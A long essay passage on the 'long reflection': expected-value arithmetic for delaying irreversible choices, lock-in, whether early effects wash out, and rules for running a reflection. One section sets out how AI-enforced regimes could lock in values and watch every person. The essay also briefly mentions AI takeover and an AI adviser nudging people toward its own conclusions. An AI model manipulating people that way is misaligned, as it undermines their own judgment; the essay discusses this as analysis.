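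Acting now has an expected value of 0.5. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 multiplied by the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is above 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. Even with a 37% risk that humanity destroys itself during the reflection, waiting would have a slightly higher expected value than acting now.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The example is useful because it shows which assumptions matter.

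| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value after waiting, given survival | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 |
| The wrong choice is still worth 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Five independent choices must all be right | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.095 |
| Later people use what they learned 30% of the time, and otherwise choose as well as people now | 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
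| Later people use what they learned 30% of the time, and otherwise are right only 30% of the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | Waiting always loses |

The second and third rows show how premise 3 affects the argument. If the wrong choice still secures 60% of the value, waiting is worthwhile only when humanity's chance of surviving the wait is above about 87%. But if the target is so narrow that five separate choices must all be right, a modest improvement in each makes the overall result about ten times better, and waiting is worthwhile even if humanity will probably not survive it.

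The figures in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) lead to a similar result. He thinks humanity has a better than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future it gets will probably be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. Using 80% and 10% as illustrative figures, he calculates that raising the 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the 20% risk of not surviving. He uses this to compare two kinds of altruistic work, but the calculation also applies to waiting. A reflection that improved the future from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible one would break even if it carried a 20% risk of catastrophe. Anyone who finds that reckless has reason to doubt either the figures or the scale used to value futures.

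### When later people do not use what they learn

In the fourth row, people do the reflecting but usually ignore the results. They might not care about doing what is right, or a majority might outvote those who do. They act on what they learned 30% of the time, and have a 0.8 chance of being right when they do. In the other 70% of cases their chance is 0.5, the same as ours. Their overall chance of being right is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.59, which raises the threshold for waiting from 0.625 to about 0.85.

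Gloor raised a stronger version of this worry in 2018 when writing about downside-focused views, which in practice mainly recommend making bad outcomes less likely. People who hold these views fear that settling space could create suffering on an enormous scale, so they may doubt that preventing extinction is good. Some effective altruists replied that survival has option value, because wiser descendants can work out whether the pessimists are right and, if so, leave space unsettled. MacAskill had made a related point in his January 2018 interview, where he said that keeping our options open was another reason to prevent extinction over the next few centuries.

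Gloor replies that this plan protects people from bad futures only where they least need protecting. If the people who control the future are careful, altruistic and willing to change course, they will already have avoided most of the worst outcomes. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* (2023) collects his objection with similar ones and adds that the inhabitants of a terrible world would be very unlikely to have both the ability and the motivation to reflect and agree to stop. If they had both, their world would probably not have become so terrible.

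The 30% in the example doesn't fully capture this, because the example assumes that careful societies were no more likely than others to be right before they reflected. Suppose instead that societies careful enough to use the results would have been right 70% of the time without reflection. Reflection then improves their chances by 10 percentage points, not 30. Since they make up 30% of cases, the overall chance of being right rises by only three points, from 50% to 53%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of surviving the wait is above about 94%.

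*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would decide worse than we could now. The last row of the table shows a similar case. Later people are right only 30% of the time when they ignore what they learned, and waiting loses even if survival is certain. Waiting wins only if that 30% is raised above about 37%.

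Gloor concedes that even after a long reflection there would still be some risk of terrible outcomes to reduce, so the people in charge could use what they had learned. He also grants that our descendants will know more about the world, and that new ideas, about infinite value for instance, might change which risks look most important. And if many people come to favour creating very good futures after reflecting, that is itself a sign that the future will go better by their standards than it now seems. He concludes that option value raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", but not enough to make it a top priority for someone who gives only a small credence to views that prize very good futures. The 2023 post likewise opposes increasing the risk of extinction and argues only for putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

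These critics are attacking a case for preventing extinction, not a case for reflecting before settling space. One commenter complained that the title of the 2023 post would lead people to think that keeping options open never works. A successful long reflection would be a case where it does work, with careful people in charge. So the objection doesn't reduce the value of a long reflection, but it does weaken the hope that one will follow as long as humanity survives. Pettigrew (2022) similarly argues in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one, because they may make the future long without making it happy.

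Ord noticed that some options are dangerous to keep. In the passages MichaelA quotes, he suggests that humanity might try to minimise lock-in, but adds that some choices, such as deliberately ending the human species, would destroy many others. Ruling these out permanently would lock in only the minimisation of lock-in, but Ord would rather make them slow or difficult, for example by requiring a large majority, in case later generations find a good reason for one of them. Such requirements help prevent rash decisions, but they wouldn't stop a cruel majority large enough to meet them.

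Another commenter on the 2023 post thinks that even reflective people could do terrible things, because many humans have values the commenter finds horrifying. Such people might want harsh retribution, or accept huge risks of suffering in exchange for huge benefits. Keeping options open is most reassuring if you will be the one choosing among them. The commenter compares humanity to machines that hold a long reflection on whether to turn the universe into green or blue paperclips.

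### Why anti-realists might wait too

In the example, one choice is right and the other wrong, so anti-realists may think there is nothing to wait for. MacAskill replies that they can usually translate the argument by replacing "the correct moral view" with the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. Premise 1 then means that what we want now is probably quite different from what we would want after that process, and the 0.8 is the chance that a later choice would satisfy those preferences. The arithmetic stays the same. *For A Deep Reflection* compares this to wanting to make the universe as beautiful as possible. Someone with that goal would have good reason to think carefully about how to achieve it, even if they didn't believe beauty was objective.

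In 2018, MacAskill gave about half his credence to error theory, the view that nothing is good or bad. Error theory doesn't count against waiting, because if it is true, a delay does no harm. The decision therefore depends on the views on which something matters.

Stefan Torges describes a limit to the translation in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay in Forethought's *ForeWord*. Suppose an AI predicts that after enough reflection you would want to fill the world with a particular crystalline structure. You don't value the structure now, and hearing the prediction doesn't change that. Only going through the reflection could. Different ways of reflecting might also lead to different values, and no single way has a special claim to your trust.

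Anti-realists therefore have a reason to wait only if they already care about what they would want on reflection. Most people do, up to a point. Someone who is furious with a colleague may be glad next week that a friend talked them out of sending an email. Deferring to whatever you would want after thousands of years of thought is a much bigger step, because you might find the result alien or even repellent today.

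Anti-realists also have to care about other people's reflection. Realists can hope that anyone who thinks well for long enough will find the same answer, but anti-realists can't count on that, and distant descendants with different starting points would do most of the thinking in a 10,000-year reflection. Among anti-realists, the case for waiting is therefore strongest for those who expect these descendants to end up with preferences like their own, or to reach a compromise that gives their own some weight.

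## Which choices would have to wait

Premise 2 of the argument for waiting is that humanity will face some choices it cannot undo. In one sense no choice can be undone, because nobody can change the past, and Hanson objects that ordinary social change is irreversible too. If every choice that is irreversible in these senses had to wait, people in a long reflection could hardly do anything, so the proposal needs a narrower test.

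### Degrees of irreversibility

Environmental scientists often use "irreversible" vaguely. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2025) found 91 articles that relied on the idea, and about three quarters of them didn't define it. Some researchers call a change irreversible if it will outlast any period people care about, even if it might eventually reverse. Others mean that the change can never be reversed, as when a species dies out.

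For a long reflection, it helps to distinguish three kinds of change. A change is reversible in principle if the laws of physics allow somebody to restore the earlier state. It is reversible in practice if people will have the means to restore that state and will be willing to do so. It is irreversible if no amount of effort could restore it.

A settlement 50 light-years away falls between a new tax, which a government can repeal without too much disruption, and human extinction, which is irreversible. A government on Earth could in principle send a fleet to remove the settlement, but a fleet travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 500 years to arrive, and the settlers might fight. Planners should therefore treat founding such a settlement much like an irreversible step. A choice also has to matter enough to justify waiting. Ord would delay only steps that might cause an existential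 catastrophe, which excludes the permanent loss of a beetle species.

A choice can be permanent even when someone has the power to reverse it. A dictator could abolish the dictatorship, but if the dictator never wants to and nobody else can, the regime is as permanent as one that no one could change. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill calls such cases central to what people mean by lock-in, and objects that definitions based on the impossibility of escape leave them out.

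### Lock-in and lasting changes to the odds

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run form was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Extinction counts, and so does a wave of settlers leaving in many directions if nobody can ever coordinate them again.

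They admit that this definition counts both a leader who rashly imposes today's opinions and a society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind as cases of lock-in. A long reflection is meant to prevent the leader's choice and arrive at the thoughtful society, so it can't aim to avoid all lock-in in this sense, only lock-in that happens before people have done the thinking.

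MacAskill prefers to talk about persistent path-dependence rather than lock-in. An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably changes the expected value of the future. Lock-in is a large amount of path-dependence, and no sharp line separates it from smaller amounts. If democracy and autocracy are equally likely to prevail in the long run, an event that raises democracy's chances to 99% locks it in. One that raises them to 60% doesn't, but it still changes the expected value of the future about a fifth as much.

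MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after someone builds superintelligence that does what its makers want. Even if the dominant country's government later changed beyond recognition, the outcome could still affect how good the future is likely to be. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord similarly argues that if society has several possible long-term equilibria, early actions may decide which one it reaches. This is a problem for a long reflection, because people can't postpone every war or election that might affect the long-term future the way they can postpone settling the stars.

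### How AI could preserve values for millions of years

Past rulers have tried to make their regimes permanent and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make a permanent regime technically feasible. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so their argument doesn't require superintelligence. They mainly claim that lock-in is possible, not that it is likely.

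A regime first needs a detailed record of its values. Writing is a poor way to keep one, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that arose after they died. Such questions could be answered by a stored mind, such as a digital emulation of a human brain or an AI that had discussed thousands of borderline cases with the founders.

The record must then survive. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), an earlier summary on the EA Forum, Finnveden estimated how much storage this would take. Based on a failure rate for ordinary computer memory, a single bit has about a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without an error. Finnveden's solution is to store several copies of each bit and reset them every day to the majority value. With three copies, a petabyte (about a million gigabytes) would still pick up about a million errors in a billion years, but with five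 it would have a 99.99% chance of picking up none. Keeping all five copies in each of five places, in case of earthquakes or careless deletion, brings the total to 25. The economist Philip Trammell asked whether that much redundancy would put a civilisation at a disadvantage against its rivals. Finnveden replied that the burden would be small if only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the decision-makers, needed this protection.

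The regime also needs AI systems that follow the record. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a regime could solve an easier version of the problem than the one AI companies face. The systems would only need human-level ability and values close to the founders'. They could be slow and expensive, because a dominant regime could forbid competing systems.

An AI's values can drift even if they are stored perfectly, because it has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns may change what it wants. The regime could handle hard cases by starting fresh copies of the original mind, briefing each one differently, and letting them argue. It could frequently reset its working systems to a state it had already tested, and have less experienced copies supervise the others. If some line of thought kept changing the AIs' values, the regime could forbid it,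 and in the extreme case it would stop all philosophy.

Finally, the regime has to survive its enemies and natural disasters. Ord put the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate humanity would last a million years on average. A civilisation of AIs should do better, because asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by darkening the sky, which would do much less harm to machines that run on nuclear power.

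The regime could guard against rebels by assigning an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain, or $87,600 per person per year. The price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. Two more decades at that rate would bring the cost down to about $2,400. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or escaping into space.

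### What could still break such a regime

This assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that it could then last for millions of years on Earth, because a regime willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most of the situations that change values. They are less sure about keeping AI values stable, since they can't rule out every source of drift. Leaving aside encounters with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

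Aliens are the most likely outside threat to the regime, because they might be stronger at first contact, but contact is probably billions of years away. The regime would also end when usable energy ran out. Finnveden and colleagues worry about a nearer threat, cyberattacks, which could do more damage in a very centralised world.

Philosophy might also undo a lock-in, because if all institutions that think hard about ethics eventually reach the same conclusions, only those that refuse to think about it could lock in something else. Dai raised another problem in the comments. Suppose a civilisation has committed itself to maximising pleasure, and its AIs are convinced by an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument exploits a flaw in their reasoning, and the design actually produces something else. Dai doesn't see how anyone could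 build a filter that reliably blocks such arguments. Finnveden suggested being "unreasonably conservative" and letting no AI do anything that resembles ethics, but added that this seemed a bad idea.

Dai also asked how much value lock-in would destroy. If the only workable method loses 99% of the universe's potential value, that matters more than whether the method is feasible. A loss that large is a good reason for thoughtful people not to try lock-in, but it would do little to stop others. A ruler who cares mainly about staying in power may accept the loss, and everyone else would be stuck with it.

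### MacAskill's mechanisms

MacAskill starts from the premise that such regimes are feasible and asks what else could make early choices last. He discusses six main mechanisms and describes their likelihood mostly in words rather than numbers.

**AI-enforced institutions.** A dominant power could have an AGI enforce a constitution, store copies of the AGI in many places, and reload the original to check that later versions had stayed loyal. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. Two countries could do the same with a treaty if each could verify the other's AIs. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus of a 77% chance of AGI by 2045 and 90% by 2100, and thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to emerge in the decades after AGI arrives.

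**Concentrated power.** Competition forces societies to change, and a world government or a single dominant country would have no competitors. A dictator could also avoid hearing opposing arguments. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion is fairly likely to concentrate power, because a small lead could quickly become decisive. Even if no small group takes over, he expects one country or alliance to end up far stronger than the rest.

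**Space settlement.** MacAskill finds it plausible that star systems are much easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely, and he says lasting effects would follow by default. Settlement might also begin soon after an intelligence explosion. He estimates that the Sun's total energy output over a few minutes or hours would be enough to send small craft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies still within reach.

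**Immortal rulers.** Death removes rulers, and their successors often want something different. MacAskill expects an intelligence explosion to make indefinite lifespans possible. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues, however, cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that without ageing the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer, which suggests most dictators lose power for other reasons. But if AI had already removed the danger of coups and invasions, death might be the main limit left.

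**Designed beings.** Values change partly because children don't simply inherit them from their parents. MacAskill thinks most future beings will probably be AIs whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator whose citizens were all designed to be loyal would hardly need secret police. Even a democracy could entrench the moral opinions of its day by building them into the next generation.

**Self-modification.** MacAskill thinks people will probably become able to choose exactly what they believe and want. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence. People could also give themselves desires they would then not want to change, such as the desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire.

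A commenter on his summary of the essay, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, objected that designed beings and self-modification would speed up evolution, so that groups with fixed values would lose to those that could still change. This is plausible while groups compete, but much less so if one power dominates everyone or each group can defend its own star systems. Designed beings and self-modification therefore probably produce lock-in only if power is concentrated or space is settled. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and a co-author name AI-enforced institutions and the division of space as the two most plausible mechanisms for lock-in, and think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

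None of these technologies has to exist when the process starts. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". After ten doublings, each new term would last over 10,000 years. But the government has to succeed every time. If each term carried a 10% risk of losing power, the chance of getting through ten in a row would be about 35%, and it would keep falling towards zero with each further term. Lock-in therefore requires the risk to shrink fast enough from one term to the next.

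MacAskill estimates that about a third of the expected variance in the future's value will be resolved this century, mostly by events other than extinction or an AI takeover. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, he gave a more than 50% chance that some event by 2100 will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation. He said the figure would be lower for events whose effects are also predictable.

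### Whether early effects wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now will matter in the distant future. Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, states this worry as a trade-off. More may be at stake further ahead, but our predictions get worse the further ahead we look. If they worsen quickly enough, we should base our choices on near-term effects.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that anything we can do now has a negligible expected benefit a billion years ahead. Suppose we survive the next 10,000 years and lock in good values, and the chance of something undoing this is then only 1% per million years. The chance that these values last a billion years is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. They would have a better than even chance of lasting that long only if the risk were below about 0.07% per million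 years.

Schwitzgebel also thinks we can't tell which actions would help. He supposes that a nuclear war has a 5% chance of ending humanity, but otherwise frightens the survivors into cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. The war would then raise humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years from 13.3% to 14.0%. He uses the example to show how easily someone can invent a story about the far future and attach numbers to it.

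MacAskill replies that past change is weak evidence of endless change. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in a slot. The analogy shows only that change can stop, so his reply depends mainly on the causes of change. Rulers die, heirs disagree with them, inventions upset the balance of power, and neighbours invade. Each of these causes could end, and inventions would stop once nothing important was left to invent. If they all ended, the yearly chance of disruption would fall over time, and Schwitzgebel's constant 1% would be the wrong model.

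MacAskill also denies that extinction is a special case. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. After an AI takeover, the AIs would go on to build a civilisation of their own, so people who worry about takeover for the sake of the far future already accept that it matters who controls civilisation. A commenter on Hutchinson's post adds that if spreading through space protects humanity from extinction, it may protect our ideas and social structures in the same way.

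Hutchinson still has a strong intuition that the effects of our actions fade over time, and notes that AGI would bring a burst of new technology, which has tended to upset earlier plans. But she doubts that this intuition is reliable in a world so unlike ours. Schwitzgebel, who also considers AI-enforced values, doubts that anyone could bind creative and intelligent descendants forever, and thinks a very rigid system might fail when something unforeseen happened.

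Schwitzgebel's argument is strongest against confident claims about the next billion years. The case for waiting doesn't depend on such long timescales, because a mistake that lasted 10 million years would still last a thousand times longer than a 10,000-year reflection. But if even large mistakes corrected themselves within a few centuries, there would be little reason to wait, since settlers could work out their values as they went. The case for the long reflection therefore depends on a substantial chance that the effects of some early choices would last.

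### Sorting the hard cases

In most cases, whether a step would have to wait depends on two things. The first is whether later people could undo it without losing too much. The second is whether it would change who those people are, or what they want, so that they no longer wished to undo it. Most of the steps below could go ahead in one form but would have to wait in another.

| Step | Could go ahead | Would have to wait |
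|---|---|---|
| Sending one probe to another star | A probe that only observes | A probe that can build a settlement |
| Mining the asteroids | Mining under licences that expire | Permanent ownership of much of the solar system |
| Germline editing | Removing a disease gene in some families | Redesigning a generation's temperament or values |
| Radical life extension | Treatments that people can stop | Unlimited terms for rulers who no longer age |
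| Creating digital minds | A small, protected number | Mass creation, or votes for minds that can copy themselves |
| Founding a world authority | Limited powers that lapse unless renewed | A permanent government enforced by AI |

The probe is a hard case because one could be enough. MacAskill describes small craft carrying an AGI and tiny robots that would build an industrial base on arrival, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. People might therefore be able to change their minds after launch, if the AGI still obeyed them. Hutchinson expects later probes to overtake the early ones, which would make an early launch less final. This argument holds for slow probes. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need 5,000 years to cover 50 light-years, so one fifty times faster could leave 1,000 years later and still arrive 3,900 years earlier. But a probe at 99%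 of the speed of light with a ten-year lead would stay ahead of any pursuer for at least 990 light-years.

Mining an asteroid permanently uses up its ore, but there are many asteroids, and losing a few would hardly limit humanity's options. Ownership is more dangerous, because a company with a permanent claim to most of the solar system's raw materials might become too powerful for anyone to take the claim away.

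Germline editing changes the DNA that people pass on to their children. If doctors remove a disease gene from some families, the original version still exists elsewhere, and later doctors could put it back. Editing a whole generation to be more obedient would be harder to reverse, even if the technology existed, because the people deciding whether to reverse it would themselves have been made more obedient. Raising intelligence falls between the two, because it might make people better at noticing a mistake but could also change their values in ways nobody intended.

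A treatment for ageing doesn't commit anyone to living forever, so by this test it wouldn't have to wait. But it could slow moral change. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's view that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and suspects that moral progress may work the same way. A society of very long-lived people might need other ways of giving younger people a say.

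Nobody can undo the creation of a digital mind without ending that mind, which may be as wrong as killing a person. Having a child is irreversible in the same way, and one more mind doesn't determine humanity's future. But digital minds could multiply quickly enough to do so. If one mind copied itself once a day and every copy did the same, there would be more than 8 billion of them after 33 days. If they all had votes, humans could no longer withdraw those votes without the copies' consent.

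*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example of how a world authority might do more harm than good. In the example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons have a 1% chance of causing extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable. Compared with a future that has neither the risk nor the government, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. The government is therefore worth having only if the permanent loss is below 1%. A temporary authority would avoid most of this loss if it gave up power on time, but it may be able to use ten years in power to secure another twenty.

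### When nobody decides

Postponing a decision doesn't always keep it open. If governments can't agree on who may own other star systems, ownership may go to whoever gets there first, and the groups that are strongest when settlement becomes possible will take nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill argues that the way people allocate the stars has lasting effects even if nobody intends it to.

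The same could happen with digital minds. If legislators put off the question of rights until philosophers understand consciousness, companies may by then own billions of minds, and industries will depend on keeping them as property. A later government could still free them, but it would be much harder.

A long reflection therefore needs interim rules, and those rules can have lasting effects. Even a ban on settlement requires somebody to enforce it and somebody to decide who may leave first when it ends.

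## How a long reflection could be run

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill suggests some interim rules for a world that is still working out its values. It should have as much cultural and intellectual diversity as possible. People should be fairly free to migrate, because someone's move to another society is at least some evidence that it is better for them. Everyone should discourage "lying, bullshitting, and brainwashing", especially by people in power. And no culture should become strong enough to conquer all the others through war or economic domination. He adds that this might require international norms or laws to stop any single country from becoming too populous.

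MacAskill hopes these rules would steer cultural evolution, in which some ideas and ways of life spread while others die out. A culture can spread because its members have more children or because its economy grows faster, and he points out that neither makes it morally better. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that good moral arguments also influence what people believe, but only weakly. The rules would limit some of the stronger influences so that arguments could have more effect.

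Ord would rather rely on the informal process that has already changed people's moral views than propose rules like these, but he wants that process to improve. In an interview (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*), Koehler asked him whether the long reflection would end up looking like politics, with all its tribalism. Ord answered that political debate today is very poor, and that people would have to try very hard to have a good public conversation about the future.

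MacAskill's rules leave most of this informal process unchanged. They don't specify who should discuss what, and in one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill said humanity shouldn't commit itself to a single method of moral inquiry. But his rules do require somebody to decide what counts as brainwashing and which country has become too strong, a role that doesn't exist in Ord's process.

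Larks, who writes on the EA Forum, criticized the rules in a 2022 essay included in the *Long Reflection Reading List*. Larks presented the essay as a red-team exercise, a search for ways the plan could fail, including ways that MacAskill never intended.

### Migration and the population cap

Larks objects that migration can reward a society for living off others. Suppose people in one country raise many children, which is expensive and tiring, while nobody in the country next door has any. The childless country can use the money it saves to make life pleasant, and every year some young adults move there. Net migration makes it look like the better country, but if its neighbour copied it, both would be empty within a lifetime. A country that extorted money from its neighbours could attract migrants in the same way.

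This doesn't refute MacAskill's claim, which is only that migration is some evidence of what is good for the migrants. But that makes it weak evidence about morality. Free Europeans moved willingly to colonies that depended on slave labour, and the enslaved people couldn't leave, so migration figures would have counted in those colonies' favour. The figures also leave out any harm to animals or to people who don't exist yet.

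A cap on population would weaken the evidence further. Larks thinks the United States and close allies such as Britain and Canada might already be able to conquer the world. If the long reflection began tomorrow, the United States might therefore have to stop immigration, and perhaps deport people, even if many people wanted to live there. People who expected a country to reach its cap might rush to move there first, like depositors in a bank run. And if births took a country over its cap, it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the cap without atrocities.

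A country at its cap could still count the people who applied to move there, so some of the evidence would remain. The larger problem is that population is a poor measure of power. India has about four times as many people as the United States but much less ability to conquer the world. Limits on weapons would serve MacAskill's purpose better. He mentions population limits only as a possibility.

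Larks also finds a mistake in MacAskill's comparison of the cap with antitrust law. US and EU law allows monopolies and forbids only certain unfair ways of gaining or using monopoly power. An equivalent rule for countries would forbid growth through slavery but allow it through births and immigration. That would be fairer, but it wouldn't do what MacAskill wants, because a country that grew strong by fair means could still conquer the others.

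### Diversity without war

A world of many independent powers also has dangers. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, finds a tension in MacAskill's book. MacAskill is wary of world government, partly because military rivalry has produced new technology, but he also warns that a great-power war could lead to human extinction. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, from the same series, adds a historical example. MacAskill is fascinated by the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period of great philosophical variety in ancient China, but it is also known as the Warring States period. The post claims only that variety benefits from the absence of an empire, not that it requires war. A long reflection would need this variety without war, since it starts only once existential risk is very low.

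Schliesser also complains that MacAskill says little about institutions. When MacAskill recommends political experiments, he mostly means more cultural and intellectual diversity, and the only one he mentions with approval is Deng Xiaoping's charter cities in China. That leaves open who would protect a small society that wanted to live differently from its neighbours.

The rules can also conflict. If most people move to the same few countries, diversity falls. A sect that keeps its children away from outside ideas adds to the world's diversity, but it may be brainwashing them.

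### Whether good thinking needs competition

Larks mainly worries that people would think less clearly without hard competition. In the past, a tribe that became too self-destructive could no longer hunt, and a firm that misjudged its customers lost money. If a long reflection removed these penalties, ideas would spread for other reasons, such as being fun to believe, making the believer look good, or helping a group demand resources and punish anyone who disagreed. Larks sees universities as a warning because an academic's career depends on colleagues' opinions, whereas most investors and employers care much more about people's productivity than their beliefs. Larks also cites Japan, which largely shut out the world for more than two centuries and, as far as Larks knows, made no great intellectual advance as a result.

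A rule against lying would not prevent this, because people can reason badly without lying. Researchers can rerun an analysis until it gives the result they expected, and most people avoid thoughts that might lose them friends.

The objection is stronger for factual beliefs than for moral ones. An army with wrong maps is likely to lose, but slave owners who thought slavery was right often became rich. Larks replies that some moral truths may be tied to facts. For example, the value of freedom may depend on what happens when people are free to choose. Larks also replies that practical work teaches habits that are useful in ethics, such as following a long argument and being open to new ones. The second reply seems right to me, but engineering, science and commerce could maintain those habits without war.

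### Growth, and reflecting while expanding

Much of Larks's case assumes that economic growth stops, which MacAskill did not propose. In the passages Larks quotes, MacAskill says that faster growth doesn't show a society to be morally superior, and that humanity should spend many centuries reflecting before it spreads to the stars. Larks grants that these passages may not forbid growth, but thinks it is natural to read them as calling for harsh limits, and that future generations might adopt that reading if nobody objected. That reading doesn't fit the other versions of the long reflection well. In MacAskill's 2018 version, people have far more advanced technology than we do, and Ord expects progress to continue in most areas.

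Larks argues that if growth stopped, people could get richer only at one another's expense. They would put their effort into politics instead of production and use moral arguments to claim a larger share, so moral debate would be mostly propaganda.

The proposal does ban settling other stars, and Larks expects the ban to limit growth eventually. A rough calculation suggests when. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun's output is about 19 trillion times that. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,500 years. Energy use could therefore keep growing throughout a reflection of a few centuries, but in one lasting 10,000 years, its growth would have to stop or become very slow. Settling other stars wouldn't change this much, because after 10,000 years of 2% growth, humanity would need the output of more than 10⁷² Suns, and the Milky Way has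 only a few hundred billion stars.

Larks concludes that humanity should reflect while its economy grows and it settles the galaxy, not beforehand. MacAskill and Ord could accept growth during the reflection, but the conclusion about settlement doesn't follow. The benefits Larks describes come from people trading, competing and arguing with one another, and settlements many light-years apart could do very little of that.

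### Judgment calls before the start

These rules are for whole societies and don't specify how anyone should reflect. Gloor addresses this in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He divides a reflection procedure into an environment, which is what a person has available, and a strategy, which is how they use it. His favourite environment is somewhere comfortable, such as a mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that can also run experiments in virtual reality. People could simulate copies of themselves who had read different philosophers first or grown up in poorer families, and then read the copies' accounts of their conclusions.

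People have to make several judgment calls before a long reflection begins, and each one can change the result. They have to choose who takes part. Someone who reflects alone for years may become lonely and bored, but someone with companions may want to impress them or may adopt their values out of sympathy. They also have to choose the order in which they hear the arguments. If people become more attached to a view each time it fits everything else they believe, the arguments they hear first have a lasting advantage. Finally, they have to decide which changes to themselves to allow. A drug or an implant might improve someone's reasoning, but they have to decide in advance whether they would trust the person they would become.

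Gloor also says that many altruists build their lives around a cause because they are desperate about the state of the world. During a long reflection, in a safe world with no urgent problems, people might be less likely to do so, and their values might turn out differently. Gloor doesn't say whether that would be better or worse.

These choices make it hard to postpone moral judgment. Gloor argues that if people are competent to design their own reflection, they may also be competent to form some moral convictions now, since they are arguably more used to basic ethical questions than to planning a series of simulated lives. He still thinks nearly everyone should stay open to some change, but denies that there is one correct point at which to stop being open-minded.

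A civilisation can test some of its judgment calls by trying several procedures at once. Half of the participants could start with the arguments for the total view, and the other half with the arguments for a critical level. If both groups reached the same conclusion, the order of the arguments probably didn't cause it. Disagreement would suggest that something about the method was unreliable, as Gloor says of repeated runs. MacAskill's diverse societies would be a large version of this test, but free migration and constant contact would make their results less independent.

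### Addiction, manipulation and unfair arguments

Gloor also lists ways reflection can go wrong. He thinks people could avoid all of them in theory but might find it hard in practice. Someone might enter a simulation to learn about different kinds of pleasure, then spend centuries there and forget why they came. Others might find the experience so strange that they break down, or impulsively settle on a set of values just to be finished. Attackers might simulate a person's reflection to work out how to influence its outcome. An AI adviser that believed it knew people's values better than they did could push them towards its own conclusions while trying to be helpful.

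The hardest case is an argument that persuades people by exploiting a quirk of the human mind. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that many people would give up everything else they value to get more of it. They might feel they had discovered a moral truth about sweets, while everyone else would think something had gone wrong.

As a precaution, some people could avoid a new argument or experience and then judge its effect on those who had tried it. But outsiders can also reject good arguments. Many people in the eighteenth century thought Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who campaigned against slavery, was eccentric. If they had been in charge of filtering out dangerous ideas, they might well have blocked his. Delaying action on a new conclusion would be safer than banning people from hearing it.

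### Who would have a say

*Reading List Preview* asks who Ord means by "we" when he writes that we will reflect on what we truly desire. The participants may be a minority who enjoy this kind of thinking. After centuries of work, they may decide that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected enough, and lose sympathy for them.

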